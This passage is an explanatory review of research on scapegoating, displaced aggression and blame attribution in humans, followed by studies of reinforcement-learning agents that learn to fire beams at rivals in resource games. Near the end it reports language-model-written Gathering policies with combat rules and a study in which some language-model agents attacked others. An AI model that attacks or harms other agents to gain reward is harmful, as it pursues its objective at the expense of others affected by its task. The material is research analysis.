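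Fan and Gong estimate that about 15 per cent of the association is mediated by a belief that attacking people of lower status has few consequences for the attacker, and about 12 per cent by a belief that inequality is justified. Contrary to their prediction, people who held the first belief more strongly were also more willing to protest against those of higher status.

A single survey cannot show that unfairness causes aggression, and every student answered the questions about unfairness before the ones about aggression, which may have linked the two in their minds. Probably either the displaced aggression scale measured something else or many students misread it. The average score was 4.21 out of 5, and one item is about expressing anger at lower-status people who did not cause it, so a literal reading would mean that the average student does this a great deal.

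### Cotton prices and lynchings

If individuals vent their anger on others, whole groups might attack minorities in hard times. Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears tested this idea in 1940 with records of lynchings in the American South between 1882 and 1930. Most of the victims were Black. Mobs killed more people in years when cotton brought in less money, and the correlation was strong. The finding became a standard illustration of displaced aggression because the victims had no influence on the cotton market.

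The correlation Hovland and Sears reported between lynchings and economic downturns has not held up well. Lynchings declined over the decades they studied while the economy grew, and two series with opposite trends will correlate even if neither affects the other. Hovland and Sears had tried to remove the trends, but Alexander Mintz argued in 1946 that their method inflated the result, and he obtained much weaker correlations. Joseph Hepworth and Stephen West reanalysed the data in 1988 with methods designed for time series and found a smaller association that was still statistically reliable. Ten years later Donald Green, Jack Glaser and Andrew Rich extended the series into the 1930s, and the association disappeared. If the theory were right, the Great Depression should have produced a wave of lynchings, but it did not.

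Even a firm correlation between cotton prices and violence would not show why the attackers acted. Bauer and colleagues, in the 2021 working-paper version of their scapegoating study, note that attackers may gain something, such as the victims' property, which would make the violence instrumental. Attackers may also sincerely believe that the minority caused their troubles, which would make it mistaken retaliation. Historical data on cotton prices cannot distinguish these motives from displaced aggression. An experiment can, by removing any gain from the attack and making it obvious who did the harm.

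### The Punishing the Scapegoat game

Bauer and colleagues ran such an experiment in eastern Slovakia in 2017. Roma people make up about 15 per cent of the population there, and most live apart from the majority, often in poverty. The main participants were 337 students aged 18 to 23 from the Slovak majority.

Each student took the role of Punisher and was matched with three strangers, called Persons A, B and C. All three had earned €8 for work.

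1. Person A, the Wrongdoer, could destroy €0, €2, €4, €6 or €8 of Person B's earnings. Nobody gained from this, including the Wrongdoer.
2. Person B, the Victim, always belonged to the Punisher's own ethnic group.
3. Person C, the Scapegoat, did nothing and did not know the Wrongdoer.
4. The Punisher decided how much of the Scapegoat's money to destroy, at a price of 10 cents per euro, for each of the five amounts that the Wrongdoer might have destroyed.

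The Punisher had €9 and could not profit from punishing. The Wrongdoer would never hear what had happened to the Scapegoat, so the punishment could not serve as a warning. To signal ethnicity without identifying anyone, the experimenters showed three sets of twenty photographs of young men and told the Punisher that each stranger was one of the twenty. They independently randomized the ethnicity of the Wrongdoer and of the Scapegoat. By the second attempt, 99 per cent of the students answered all six comprehension questions correctly.

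About 23 per cent of the students punished the Scapegoat. When the Wrongdoer had done no harm, students took almost nothing from the Scapegoat, whether he was Roma or from the majority. For each extra euro of harm, they took another €0.08 on average from a majority Scapegoat and €0.16 from a Roma one, which comes to €0.64 and €1.28 at the maximum harm of €8. The difference arose partly because more students punished a Roma Scapegoat and partly because those who did took more from him.

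Both amounts are small compared with what the students took from the Wrongdoer in a companion game, where they could punish him directly. Their response to harm was about five times as strong in that game, and at maximum harm they took an average of €5.23 from him. Most of these students, then, punished only the person responsible, while a minority directed some punishment at someone else when they could not punish him.

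#### Rival explanations

The students knew who had done the harm, and they treated Roma Scapegoats worse only after harm had occurred. This bias remained when the Wrongdoer and the victim both came from the Slovak majority, so it cannot be explained as collective punishment, in which a student punishes one Roma for harm done by another.

Three explanations remain possible. Seeing an injustice may make people angry and weaken their control over hostility they normally suppress. The Wrongdoer's behaviour may make their own bad behaviour seem more acceptable. Or the students may have disliked seeing a Roma worker earn more than a Slovak one, since the harm left the Victim with less than €8 while the Scapegoat still had the full €8.

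The last of these weakens the usual reading the most. A student who reduced the Scapegoat's income to bring it closer to the Victim's would presumably do the same if a computer fault had destroyed the Victim's earnings, but Bauer and colleagues did not test an accidental loss. The outcome still counts as scapegoating under the working test, whatever the motive.

The researchers also ran the game with 484 young Roma adults as Punishers. They punished Scapegoats too, but showed no bias against the majority. This fits the old idea that people shift punishment more easily onto a weak and disliked group than onto a strong one. The comparison is less secure than the main result, because only 77 per cent of the Roma participants had answered all the questions correctly by the second attempt. They also reacted less to the amount of harm, and every experimenter came from the Slovak majority.

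Punishment was unusually cheap in this game, which probably increased it. The Punishers were also spectators who had lost nothing, so the experiment measures how people respond to a loss within their group. An agent that has just lost its own earnings might behave differently.

### Counterparts in a trained program

Both pigeons and programs trained by reward can experience a gap between expected and actual reward. In pigeons, this gap, or something that accompanies it, leads to attack without training. A program has no such link unless a designer writes it in or attacks have earned reward in the past. If a program stopped receiving apples, it would lower its reward estimates and try other actions, including but not limited to firing at a neighbour.

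Miller's idea that aggression spreads to similar targets applies much more directly to learning agents. Suppose a program has learned that, after a large red agent takes its apple, firing at that agent recovers food worth 1. The program distinguishes other agents only by size and colour, and its learning rule has credited 0.5 to each of these two features. Firing carries a penalty of 0.3. Firing at a small red bystander then has an estimated value of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the program fires. It leaves a small blue bystander alone because that agent shares neither feature with the culprit.

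Now suppose the program has learned from other encounters that large agents fire back, which adds a penalty of 0.9. Firing at the culprit is now worth 1 − 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.2, while firing at the small red bystander is still worth 0.2. The program therefore attacks the bystander instead, much as Dollard and Miller would predict of a frightened employee, but without anger or fear. If training continues, the program will learn that shooting the bystander recovers nothing, and it will stop. Fan and Gong's students may have had in mind that attacking weak targets carries little penalty, and a program's estimates can come to reflect this in the same way.

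The carry-over of anger is harder to reproduce in a program. In a study by Bushman and colleagues, students treated an assistant more harshly hours after an unrelated insult. A program with memory could retain a trace of an earlier loss, but this would make it more aggressive towards a stranger only if aggression after such losses had previously been rewarded. Relief from attacking has no counterpart in a program whose only reward is apples.

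The bias in the Slovak game depends even more on human society. The students paid, at no benefit to themselves, to harm a stranger after someone else had harmed a member of their group. A program that maximises its own apples would never give up an apple to do that. It could still learn to treat agents of one colour worse if those agents had tended to be nearby when losses occurred, as with the harmless neighbour in the toxic area. But that would be a mistake about what caused the losses, whereas the Slovak students knew that the person they punished had done nothing.

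## Human experiments on inferring who caused a loss

Unlike the students in the Slovak experiment, people in ordinary life often see only the loss and have to infer whether anyone caused it.

### Suspecting an agent behind a loss

*Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (Morewedge, 2009) tested whether people suspect an outside agent more after losses than after gains. The first experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants judged whether a proposal came from a person or a computer. They said it came from a person more often when the division was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually good.

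This difference between human and computer partners remained when the humans had no money at stake. It could be sensible when a person keeps the remainder, because that person has a motive to be stingy and a computer does not. In later experiments, participants gambled and judged whether another participant, who was impartial, had influenced the result. They suspected this most often after losses, although they knew that wins and losses were equally likely. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, it made no difference whether they had expected to win or lose.

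If an impartial person is as likely to cause a win as a loss, neither result is evidence of interference. Someone who puts the chance of interference at one half before the gamble should still put it at one half afterwards, whatever happens. Morewedge suggests that people find intention a more satisfying explanation for bad luck than chance. But people might also suspect others because they think harder about losses, so the guesses do not establish that motive.

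The bias toward seeing an agent behind bad outcomes appears very early. Hamlin and Baron report in *Agency Attribution in Infancy* that six-month-old infants treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome, but not when it caused a good one. The bias therefore cannot come entirely from years of dealing with unkind people.

### Learning when a hidden agent interferes

People who suspect that someone else caused a loss still have to decide what they can learn from the loss about their own choice. *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments on this, with 80 and 255 participants. Participants imagined they were mining for gold and repeatedly chose between two mines that gave either gold or rocks. A hidden agent sometimes altered the result. Participants knew what kind of result the agent tended to produce, but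 not when it had interfered.

*Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which players chose between two mines. In one territory, a bandit replaced the gold with rocks on 30 per cent of turns, whichever mine the player chose. On the other turns, one mine gave gold 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In another territory, a tycoon left extra gold on 30 per cent of turns.

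The model adds one quantity to the update rule for learning from reward. V is the player's estimate of how often a mine gives gold when left alone, q is how often the player thinks the bandit interferes, and b is the probability that the mine itself produced the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 for gold and 0 for rocks.

b after rocks = (1 − V)(1 − q) / [(1 − V)(1 − q) + q]

new V = V + learning rate × (outcome − V) × b

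Suppose V is 0.7, q is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1, and the player finds rocks. The chance of rocks from an undisturbed mine is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the chance of rocks from the bandit is 0.3. The probability b that the mine was responsible is therefore 0.21 / 0.51 = 0.41. The estimate V changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.7) × 0.41 = −0.029, to 0.671. A player who ignored the bandit would lower the estimate to 0.63. If the player finds gold instead, b is 1, because the bandit never leaves gold, and the estimate rises to 0.73.

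Blaming the bandit thus slows the player's learning about the mine. If the player's favourable opinion is wrong, the estimate falls below 0.5 only after seven losses in a row, compared with four for a player who ignores the bandit. The next table compares players with different beliefs about the bandit, who in fact always interferes on 30 per cent of turns. The last two columns give the estimates that players approach if they keep trying both mines.

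| How often the player thinks the bandit interferes | Fall in an estimate of 0.7 after one loss | Eventual estimate for the better mine (truly 0.7) | Eventual estimate for the worse mine (truly 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.070 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 30% of turns | 0.029 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50% of turns | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 80% of turns | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A player who never blames the bandit underrates both mines but still prefers the better one. A player who judges the bandit's activity accurately values both mines correctly. A player who greatly overestimates the bandit's activity blames it for nearly every loss, concludes that both mines are perfect, and can no longer tell which is better.

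Participants in the 2019 experiments adjusted their learning as the model predicts. They learned less from losses when the hidden agent tended to cause losses, and less from gains when it tended to cause gains. A general reluctance to learn from bad news could not produce both patterns. In the later study, Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 31 people as they played. The model that best fitted their choices used each player's own reports of how often the agent had interfered, and it did better than a model with a separate learning rate for each kind of result in each territory.

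The scans suggest that the brain tracks two versions of the error. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, correlated with the difference between the expected and actual result. Activity in the dorsal striatum correlated with that difference after it was discounted for outside interference. These correlations do not establish that the dorsal signal changes the player's estimates.

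Even a perfectly rational player blames the bandit more when a favourite mine fails. The probability that the bandit caused the loss is 59 per cent when V is 0.7, but 38 per cent when V is 0.3. Blaming the bandit helps preserve the player's high opinion of the mine. In *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, Zamfir and Dayan (2022) found that players' beliefs about their ability in a game of skill affected how they explained their results, and that those explanations affected their beliefs.

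Children can identify who caused a loss without discounting that loss when they learn. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, gave the mining game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. The hidden agent was a robber, a generous millionaire, or a sheriff who left gold or rocks at random. Participants of every age blamed the robber for rocks more often than they blamed the sheriff, and they rarely blamed the millionaire. But the choices of children aged 7 to 12 fitted a model without hidden agents, while those of teenagers and adults fitted versions of the discounting model.

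A child could therefore say that the robber took the gold and still think less of the mine. In the terms used earlier for programs, the child blamed the robber when judging the cause but blamed the mine in the association they learned. Cohen and colleagues point out that children may have been too unsure of their guesses to rely on them. Children also varied a good deal in which model fit them best.

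Across all ages, participants found the better mine more slowly in the robber's territory than in the other two. The better mine there gave gold on 56 per cent of turns and the worse on 11 per cent, a slightly wider gap than the 86 and 43 per cent in the millionaire's territory, so the robber had not made the mines harder to tell apart. Players could have been slower because they discounted losses, or because they made the opposite mistake and abandoned a good mine after the robber struck.

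### Assigning a loss to the right partner

The mining game has only one agent to suspect, but someone who deals with several partners also has to track each one's behavior separately. In *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall (2023) studied 28 people who played a trust game with four partners in random order. In each round, the participant chose how much of $10 to give the partner. That amount quadrupled, and the partner returned up to half of it. One partner always returned more than the participant had invested, and another always returned less. The participants also played a version with four slot machines that paid out at the same rates as the partners.

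They learned to tell the partners apart better than the machines. On average they invested $1.71 with the worst partner and $2.71 in the worst machine. To measure how precisely people assigned outcomes, the researchers added a setting, CA, to the usual update rule:

change for the partner involved = learning rate × error × CA

change for each other partner = learning rate × error × (1 − CA) / number of other partners

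Suppose a partner returns $5 less than expected and the learning rate is 0.2, so the estimates fall by a total of 1. The average CA for partners was 0.74, which would lower the estimate for the partner involved by 0.74 and for each of the three other partners by about 0.09. The average for slot machines was 0.54, so the estimate for the machine involved would fall by 0.54 and for each of the others by 0.15. Participants spread losses more widely than gains. A forgetting model, in which estimates simply faded over time, fitted their choices less closely.

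A separate analysis compared each investment with the results of the rounds just before it. People tended to invest less in a slot machine after a bad result from the previous one, but slightly more in a partner after someone else had treated them badly, perhaps because the next partner looked better by comparison. The formula cannot represent this increase, because it can only spread a loss to others as a further loss. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a quarter of the blame fell on innocent partners.

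The advantage for partners might also arise because faces are easier to tell apart than coloured machines, although Lamba and colleagues cite earlier work in which people still learned faster about partners when the pictures were equally complex. In both games, people whose prefrontal brain activity distinguished more clearly between partners or machines assigned outcomes more precisely. They also earned more. This suggests an agent needs a stable, separate record for each partner before it can blame the right one.

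### Reading hostile intent into an accident

Even a person who has found the right culprit may misread the culprit's intentions. Psychologists usually measure hostile attribution with short stories. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used set of 15. Five depict deliberate harm, five depict accidents and five leave the intention unclear. In one story, the reader walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh. Participants write down why the characters acted as they did and how they themselves would respond. They also rate how intentional the act was, how angry it would make them and how much they would blame the characters.

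The ambiguous stories matter most, because seeing hostile intent in a deliberate attack is correct. Trained raters normally score the written answers. Lyu and colleagues trained two language models on half of the answers from an earlier study, and the models' scores for the other half agreed with the raters'. Using such models could make large studies much cheaper.

Lyu and colleagues describe hostile attribution as a well-documented predictor of aggression, but that does not show which comes first. A child who is often attacked has good reason to expect hostility and may also learn to fight, so one history could produce both. Aggressive people also provoke real hostility, so their expectation of it may not be a bias. To show that the bias comes first, researchers would need to measure it, control for how aggressive each person already was, and track later aggression. Changing people's interpretations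 and checking whether they become less aggressive would be stronger evidence.

Another weakness of the questionnaire is that the same person supplies both the interpretation and the imagined response. Someone who wants to retaliate may describe the other person as hostile to justify doing so.

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) found that when an action has both a good and a bad effect, adults and preschool children presume the person intended the good one. This may be consistent with the work on hostile attribution, because a visible good effect suggests an innocent motive, whereas someone who hears strangers laughing has to guess at their motive.

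### Paranoia and the expectation of change

Paranoia is an unfounded belief that others intend harm. *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference* calls the tendency to blame other people for negative events the most established bias in how paranoid people interpret social situations. This tendency could start with mistaken ideas about other people, or with a more general expectation that the world keeps changing, so that an ordinary setback looks like a sign that a friend has become an enemy.

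*Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the second idea with a card game that had no opponent. Players chose among three decks with different chances of winning. Once a player had settled on the best deck, the chances switched between decks without warning. To play well, a player had to tell a run of bad luck from a real switch.

Highly paranoid players were more likely to switch decks after a win. In an online version that became harder halfway through, they switched after 13 per cent of wins in the first half, compared with 4 per cent for other players. A model fitted to the choices suggested that the highly paranoid players expected change more strongly from the start. Rats given repeated doses of methamphetamine, a drug that can cause paranoia in people, showed a similar pattern, although they also stuck with losing options more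 than untreated rats did. In the human experiments, the differences in the model's estimates came mostly from the version that became harder.

*Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* compared a version of the game with card decks to one with a social setting during the coronavirus pandemic and found no difference. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* also found no effect of the setting, with 831 people in the card version and 707 in the version with collaborators. In the first study, the link with paranoia was present before lockdown, disappeared during lockdown and returned as society reopened.

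In *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022) had 693 people play both a card-like game and a social game. In the social game, a partner repeatedly decided whether to share ten points equally or keep them all. After each decision, the participant rated how much the partner wanted to reduce the participant's bonus and, separately, how much the partner was acting out of self-interest. Halfway through, fair partners became mostly unfair and unfair partners became mostly fair.

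More paranoid participants rated their partners higher on harmful intent but not on self-interest, and their ratings of harmful intent changed less when the partner's behaviour changed. A general problem with learning alone should have distorted both ratings in the same way. The fitted model suggests how suspicion can survive contrary evidence. When a partner became generous, these participants tended to conclude that the partner had become less selfish, but changed their view of the partner's malice little.

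The card-like game supported the general account less strongly than earlier studies had. When Barnby and colleagues controlled for age, sex, reasoning ability and understanding of the task, paranoia no longer predicted switching after wins across the whole game, but it still did after the odds had changed. People who chose more erratically in the first game also tended to expect more harmful intent in the second.

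Neither kind of game fully separates the explanations. Barnby and colleagues note that paranoid players may suspect the experimenters of rigging the cards, which would make the card game partly social. They also argue that learning about pictures of people differs from dealing with a partner whose decisions affect both players.

Switching after wins is not specific to paranoia either. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* found more of it among people who strongly held other kinds of delusion-like beliefs. Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues (2026), in *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating*, reanalysed data from 403 people and linked excessive switching to both paranoia and obsessive-compulsive disorder. They traced the switching in paranoia to beliefs about how changeable the whole game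 was, and the switching in obsessive-compulsive disorder to weaker learning about individual choices.

Expecting change therefore helps explain why paranoid people abandon good options, but not why they think others wish them harm. The separate ratings in the social game are better evidence about why they think this, and suggest that beliefs about other people contribute separately from the expectation of change.

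### When it pays to suspect too much

One defence of these biases is that a missed enemy may do far more damage than a false accusation. Lamba and colleagues relate their participants' wider spreading of losses to the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The argument can be made exact. If p is the probability that the other agent is an enemy, acting against it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed enemy)

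Suppose one agent in twenty is an enemy, and a loss occurs in 60 per cent of meetings with an enemy and 20 per cent of meetings with anyone else. After one loss, the probability that the other agent is an enemy is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or 14 per cent. If missing an enemy is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the agent should accuse when this probability is above 10 per cent. It should therefore accuse after one loss, even though it will be wrong about six times in seven. If missing an enemy is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33 per cent and the agent should not accuse. The threshold should be closer to 33 per cent when accusations start the kind of feud seen in repeated games.

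This justifies acting cautiously, but not exaggerating the belief. An agent that puts the probability of the other's guilt at 14 per cent can keep its distance without raising that estimate. If it instead stores the probability as 70 per cent, a second loss raises it to 88 per cent, when the correct value is 32 per cent. The agent will then go on accusing even after accusations carry a heavy penalty, and it will learn too little about its own choices, like the miner who blames the bandit for everything.

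The experiments offer little evidence that the biases were useful in the settings where researchers measured them. Morewedge's gamblers were judging a question of fact, and a loss gave them no better reason than a win to suspect interference. In the online card games of Reed and colleagues, highly paranoid players earned fewer points, although the difference in the smaller laboratory study was not reliable. Those games had no enemies to catch, so they could show the harm of suspicion but not its benefits. A fair test would include some real saboteurs, vary the damage they do and the penalty for a false accusation, and check whether people's suspicions change in response.

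## Simulated agents competing for scarce resources

Researchers can know exactly which agent caused each loss in a simulation, unlike in most experiments on people. However, the best-known simulations in which trained agents attack one another were designed to study cooperation, not blame.

### Dilemmas that unfold over many moves

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but if all of them do, they end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma reduces the choice to a single move. Leibo and colleagues argued that real-life cooperation takes many moves, which an agent has to learn to carry out, and that agents can cooperate to different degrees. They therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, in which "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies.

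To find out whether a game qualifies, a researcher collects some cooperative policies and some selfish ones, plays them against each other and averages the rewards. The averages have to meet four conditions:

- Two cooperators each earn more than two defectors.
- A cooperator earns more with another cooperator than with a defector.
- Two cooperators each earn more than they would by taking turns to exploit each other.
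- Defecting is tempting, either from greed, because exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating with it, or from fear, because defecting against a defector pays better than being its victim.

### The Gathering experiment

In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, two agents each earn 1 point for every apple they collect, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the rival for a set time. Hits do not change either agent's score.

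Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from an image of the nearby squares. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000. The researchers varied how quickly apples returned and how long removed agents stayed out, then counted how often the agents fired. They also varied the agents.

| Change | Beam use | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
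| Apples return more slowly | Rises | The agents compete for every apple |
| Removal lasts longer | Rises | The attacker has the apples to itself for longer |
| Agents give more weight to future reward | Rises | The extra apples come only after the attack |
| Agents have larger networks | Rises | Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples |
| Agents store more past experience | Falls | Extra experience helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim |

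Differences between the settings appeared early in training. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

In Wolfpack, a second game in the same study, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and agents with larger networks did it more, so larger networks did not make agents more selfish in general. Network size seems to have determined which skills the agents could learn, and in Gathering the harder skill was attacking.

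### Why attack pays without blame

An invented example shows how an agent can collect more apples by firing at another. Agent A can collect at most 0.2 apples per step. It shares the supply equally with agent B when both are present, and collects the full 0.2 per step while B is away. A needs 10 steps to hit B twice and collects nothing during that time, but B then stays away for 25 steps.

| New apples per step | A's harvest per step with B present | A's harvest per step with B away | Extra apples while B is away | Apples missed while attacking | Net gain |
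|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

When apples are scarce, A ends up with more of them by attacking B. In the middle row, this would also be true if B were removed for 50 steps, because A would gain 2.5 apples and miss only 1.5. In the last row, attacking never gets A more apples, however long B stays away, because A cannot collect them any faster. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for why their agents did not learn to attack when apples were extremely plentiful.

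The other findings also fit. With 0.2 new apples per step, the attack is worth about +1.05 to an agent that discounts later rewards by 1 per cent a step, but −0.33 to one that discounts them by 10 per cent. If B dodged so well that A needed 30 steps to hit it, A would miss 3 apples and gain only 2.5.

The attack is instrumental aggression rather than scapegoating, because these sums do not include B's past behaviour. A gains just as much by removing a B that has not yet touched an apple, so A does not need to believe that B caused a loss.

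The example proves only that blame is unnecessary, but the agents' design is a further reason to doubt that it was involved. Leibo and colleagues describe a policy that chooses an action from the current view, with no memory of earlier steps, so an agent could respond to a past loss only if the loss had left something visible, such as a bare patch.

Two agents that keep shooting each other may not be retaliating, even if it looks like a feud. Most versions of Gathering that qualified as social dilemmas had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. An agent facing an attacker did better by attacking too than by staying peaceful, because two attackers took turns removing each other and each had some time alone with the apples. An agent that returns to the game and sees a rival near some apples therefore has enough reason to fire, whether or not that rival removed it.

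These agents may still have blamed each other in the sense of learning to associate a rival with collecting fewer apples. That association would be correct, since the rival does take apples. Gathering has only two agents, so neither could shoot the wrong rival.

Later researchers tried the game with many more agents. *MAgent* (2017) describes a version in which agents learned to rush for the food first, then try to kill each other whenever two came close.

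### Harvesting a shared orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a simulated orchard that overharvesting could destroy. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares. It returns after 10 steps on average if more than four remain, after 100 if one or two remain, and not at all in that episode if none do. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps with one hit but doesn't directly change anyone's score.

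The agents were deep Q-networks like those in Gathering, and their training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful and the agents gradually stopped firing because it brought them nothing. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that removing another agent when apples were very scarce left more for themselves. Over time they began attacking when apples were more and more plentiful, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

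This timing counts against frustration as the cause of the attacks. Rewards should have fallen furthest below expectations when harvests collapsed, soon after episode 900. If a disappointing reward were enough to provoke an attack, firing should have increased then. Instead, conflict broke out around the time the harvest began to recover, and it spread while rewards were improving, as one would expect if agents were learning that attacking increased their reward. This is not a strong test, though, because nothing in a deep Q-network connects disappointment to firing.

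The harvest recovered because agents that the beam had removed from the game could not eat. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, drove the others out and usually kept plenty of apples growing there, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map. The armed agent collected more than they did. It could leave apples on the trees because nobody else would eat them. A territory like this works best if its owner removes intruders before they take anything, which means attacking agents that have not yet caused it any loss.

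Walls made it easier for agents to keep others out, and made rewards less equal. When all the agents could fire and each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude others took most of the apples for a long time. On a map with one especially productive region, the others never caught up.

Perolat and colleagues tested whether attacking still benefited an agent late in training by comparing policies that fired with policies that did not. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by firing, however many of the others fired. The group did best when seven agents did not fire, but each of those seven could have gained by firing.

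#### Newer learning methods

Scarcity does not always lead to this outcome. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the three phases in a single run with deep Q-networks, but agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, kept over-harvesting and never recovered.

The same researchers then replaced the reward for apples with one learned from comparisons of whole episodes. When they scored episodes on both harvest and peace, the agents became more peaceful without harvesting less. This is a practical way to reduce attacks, but it reveals little about their cause, since training might suppress attacks caused by frustration just as well as attacks with other causes.

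*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine fast simulated dilemmas, including three versions of the orchard game but not Gathering. One version is open, one has two rooms with a single entrance each, and one has rooms with two entrances, so defending a room takes two agents. Agents can use a beam to send intruders away.

With PPO and individual rewards, the average return was 67 in the open orchard, 71 when rooms had single entrances and 69 when they had double ones. Fewer than two apples remained on any of the three maps. Rooms that an agent could have defended thus made almost no difference, which suggests that these agents did not learn to hold territory as Perolat's armed agent had. When all agents shared one reward, the average returns on the same maps were 420, 338 and 342. Guo and colleagues did not count shots, so they did not directly measure attacks.

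### Evidence that would show frustration or blame

A frustrated agent would attack more after losses that its rival did not cause. To test for this, an experimenter could stop training, delete some apples just before the agent reached them, put them back, and then count the agent's shots at its rival. The apples have to be put back so that the agent sees the same scene with and without the loss. Otherwise, an agent that has learned to fire when apples are scarce would fire more just because there were fewer apples.

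The agents in Gathering could not show frustration in this test because they had no memory, so they would respond to identical scenes in the same way, apart from random exploration. The test would be informative only for agents that can retain some trace of the loss.

Attacks that bring no later gain are another possible sign of blame, but habit can produce them too. A shot five steps before the end of an episode gains the attacker almost nothing, but the agents cannot see how much time is left, so one that had learned to attack for gain would still fire. A better test would train agents in two kinds of episode, with a visible signal in those where no apples grow while a rival is away. An agent that attacks only for gain should learn not to fire in those episodes. If an agent still fired after losses, its attacks would need another explanation.

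A test for blame, like the one suggested for the pigeons, would need a culprit and a bystander that A can tell apart. After the culprit had taken A's apples, both would have to stand at the same distance from A. Firing at the culprit would suggest blame only if both were equally likely to take apples in future, since otherwise A would also gain more by removing the culprit. Perolat and colleagues' orchard had enough agents for such a test, but each agent saw all its opponents as red, so it could not have picked out a culprit that had moved in among the others.

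None of the measures in these studies or in two related ones can detect frustration or blame. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, studied an orchard game where firing also carries a penalty, as a punishment would. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) recorded which agent in each pair dominated the other.

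| Study | What the researchers measured | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Shots per step while both agents were in the game | What came before a shot and what the attacker gained |
| Perolat and colleagues | Time that agents spent in the game | Missed shots, who fired and why |
| Gao and Ventresca | Shots by each agent per episode | The target and what came before the shot |
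| *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* | Which agent dominates in each pair | What led to the conflict |
| Guo and colleagues | Apples left in the orchard | All shots |

Researchers could fill these gaps without inventing a new game. For each shot, they would log the target, the attacker's recent losses, who caused them, and the apples the attacker collected afterwards. They could also restart the simulation from the moment before the shot and see what happens if the attacker doesn't shoot. Running many such comparisons is now practical. Guo and colleagues report running a billion steps of a simple game in under three hours, compared with an estimated 150 hours for an older suite on one of its standard training libraries.

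The best subjects would be agents that already respond to what others do. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) designed a learning algorithm to train such agents, and found that the behaviour of other agents strongly influenced them. They needed a special algorithm because ordinary reward learning does not reliably produce reciprocity.

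### Attack in programs written by language models

A neural network's reasons for firing are hard to read, but those of an ordinary computer program are written in its code. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write policies for Gathering as short Python programs. Ten agents ran the same program, and the model then saw the results and revised it, three times in all. In one condition, the model saw only the average reward. In the other, it also saw scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. (Language models can also control agents directly, and *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that only some of them attacked.)

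Gallego printed a representative program from each condition. The program written from reward alone gave each agent a strip of the map but also included combat rules. An agent fired if it could finish off an opponent straight ahead, turned if one rotation would allow such a shot, chased wounded opponents up to eight squares away, and fired at any opponent within two squares. It fled if one more hit would remove it. The program written with the extra scores gave each agent the squares it could reach first, and its agents never fired.

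The program's listed conditions for firing depend on where opponents are and how many hits they have taken. None depends on whether an apple was lost or who took it, so the program attacks without blaming anyone.

Gemini's programs also gained little from attacking, by the measure the language model was trying to improve. With about 120 apple sites that refill every 25 steps, the orchard supplies at most about 4.8 apples per step. The programs collected 4.58 on average with reward-only feedback and 4.59 with the extra scores, so combat could have raised the total only slightly. Removing an agent only leaves its apples to other copies of the same program. The language model may have added combat because its instructions described the other agents as rivals and included functions for finding opponents.

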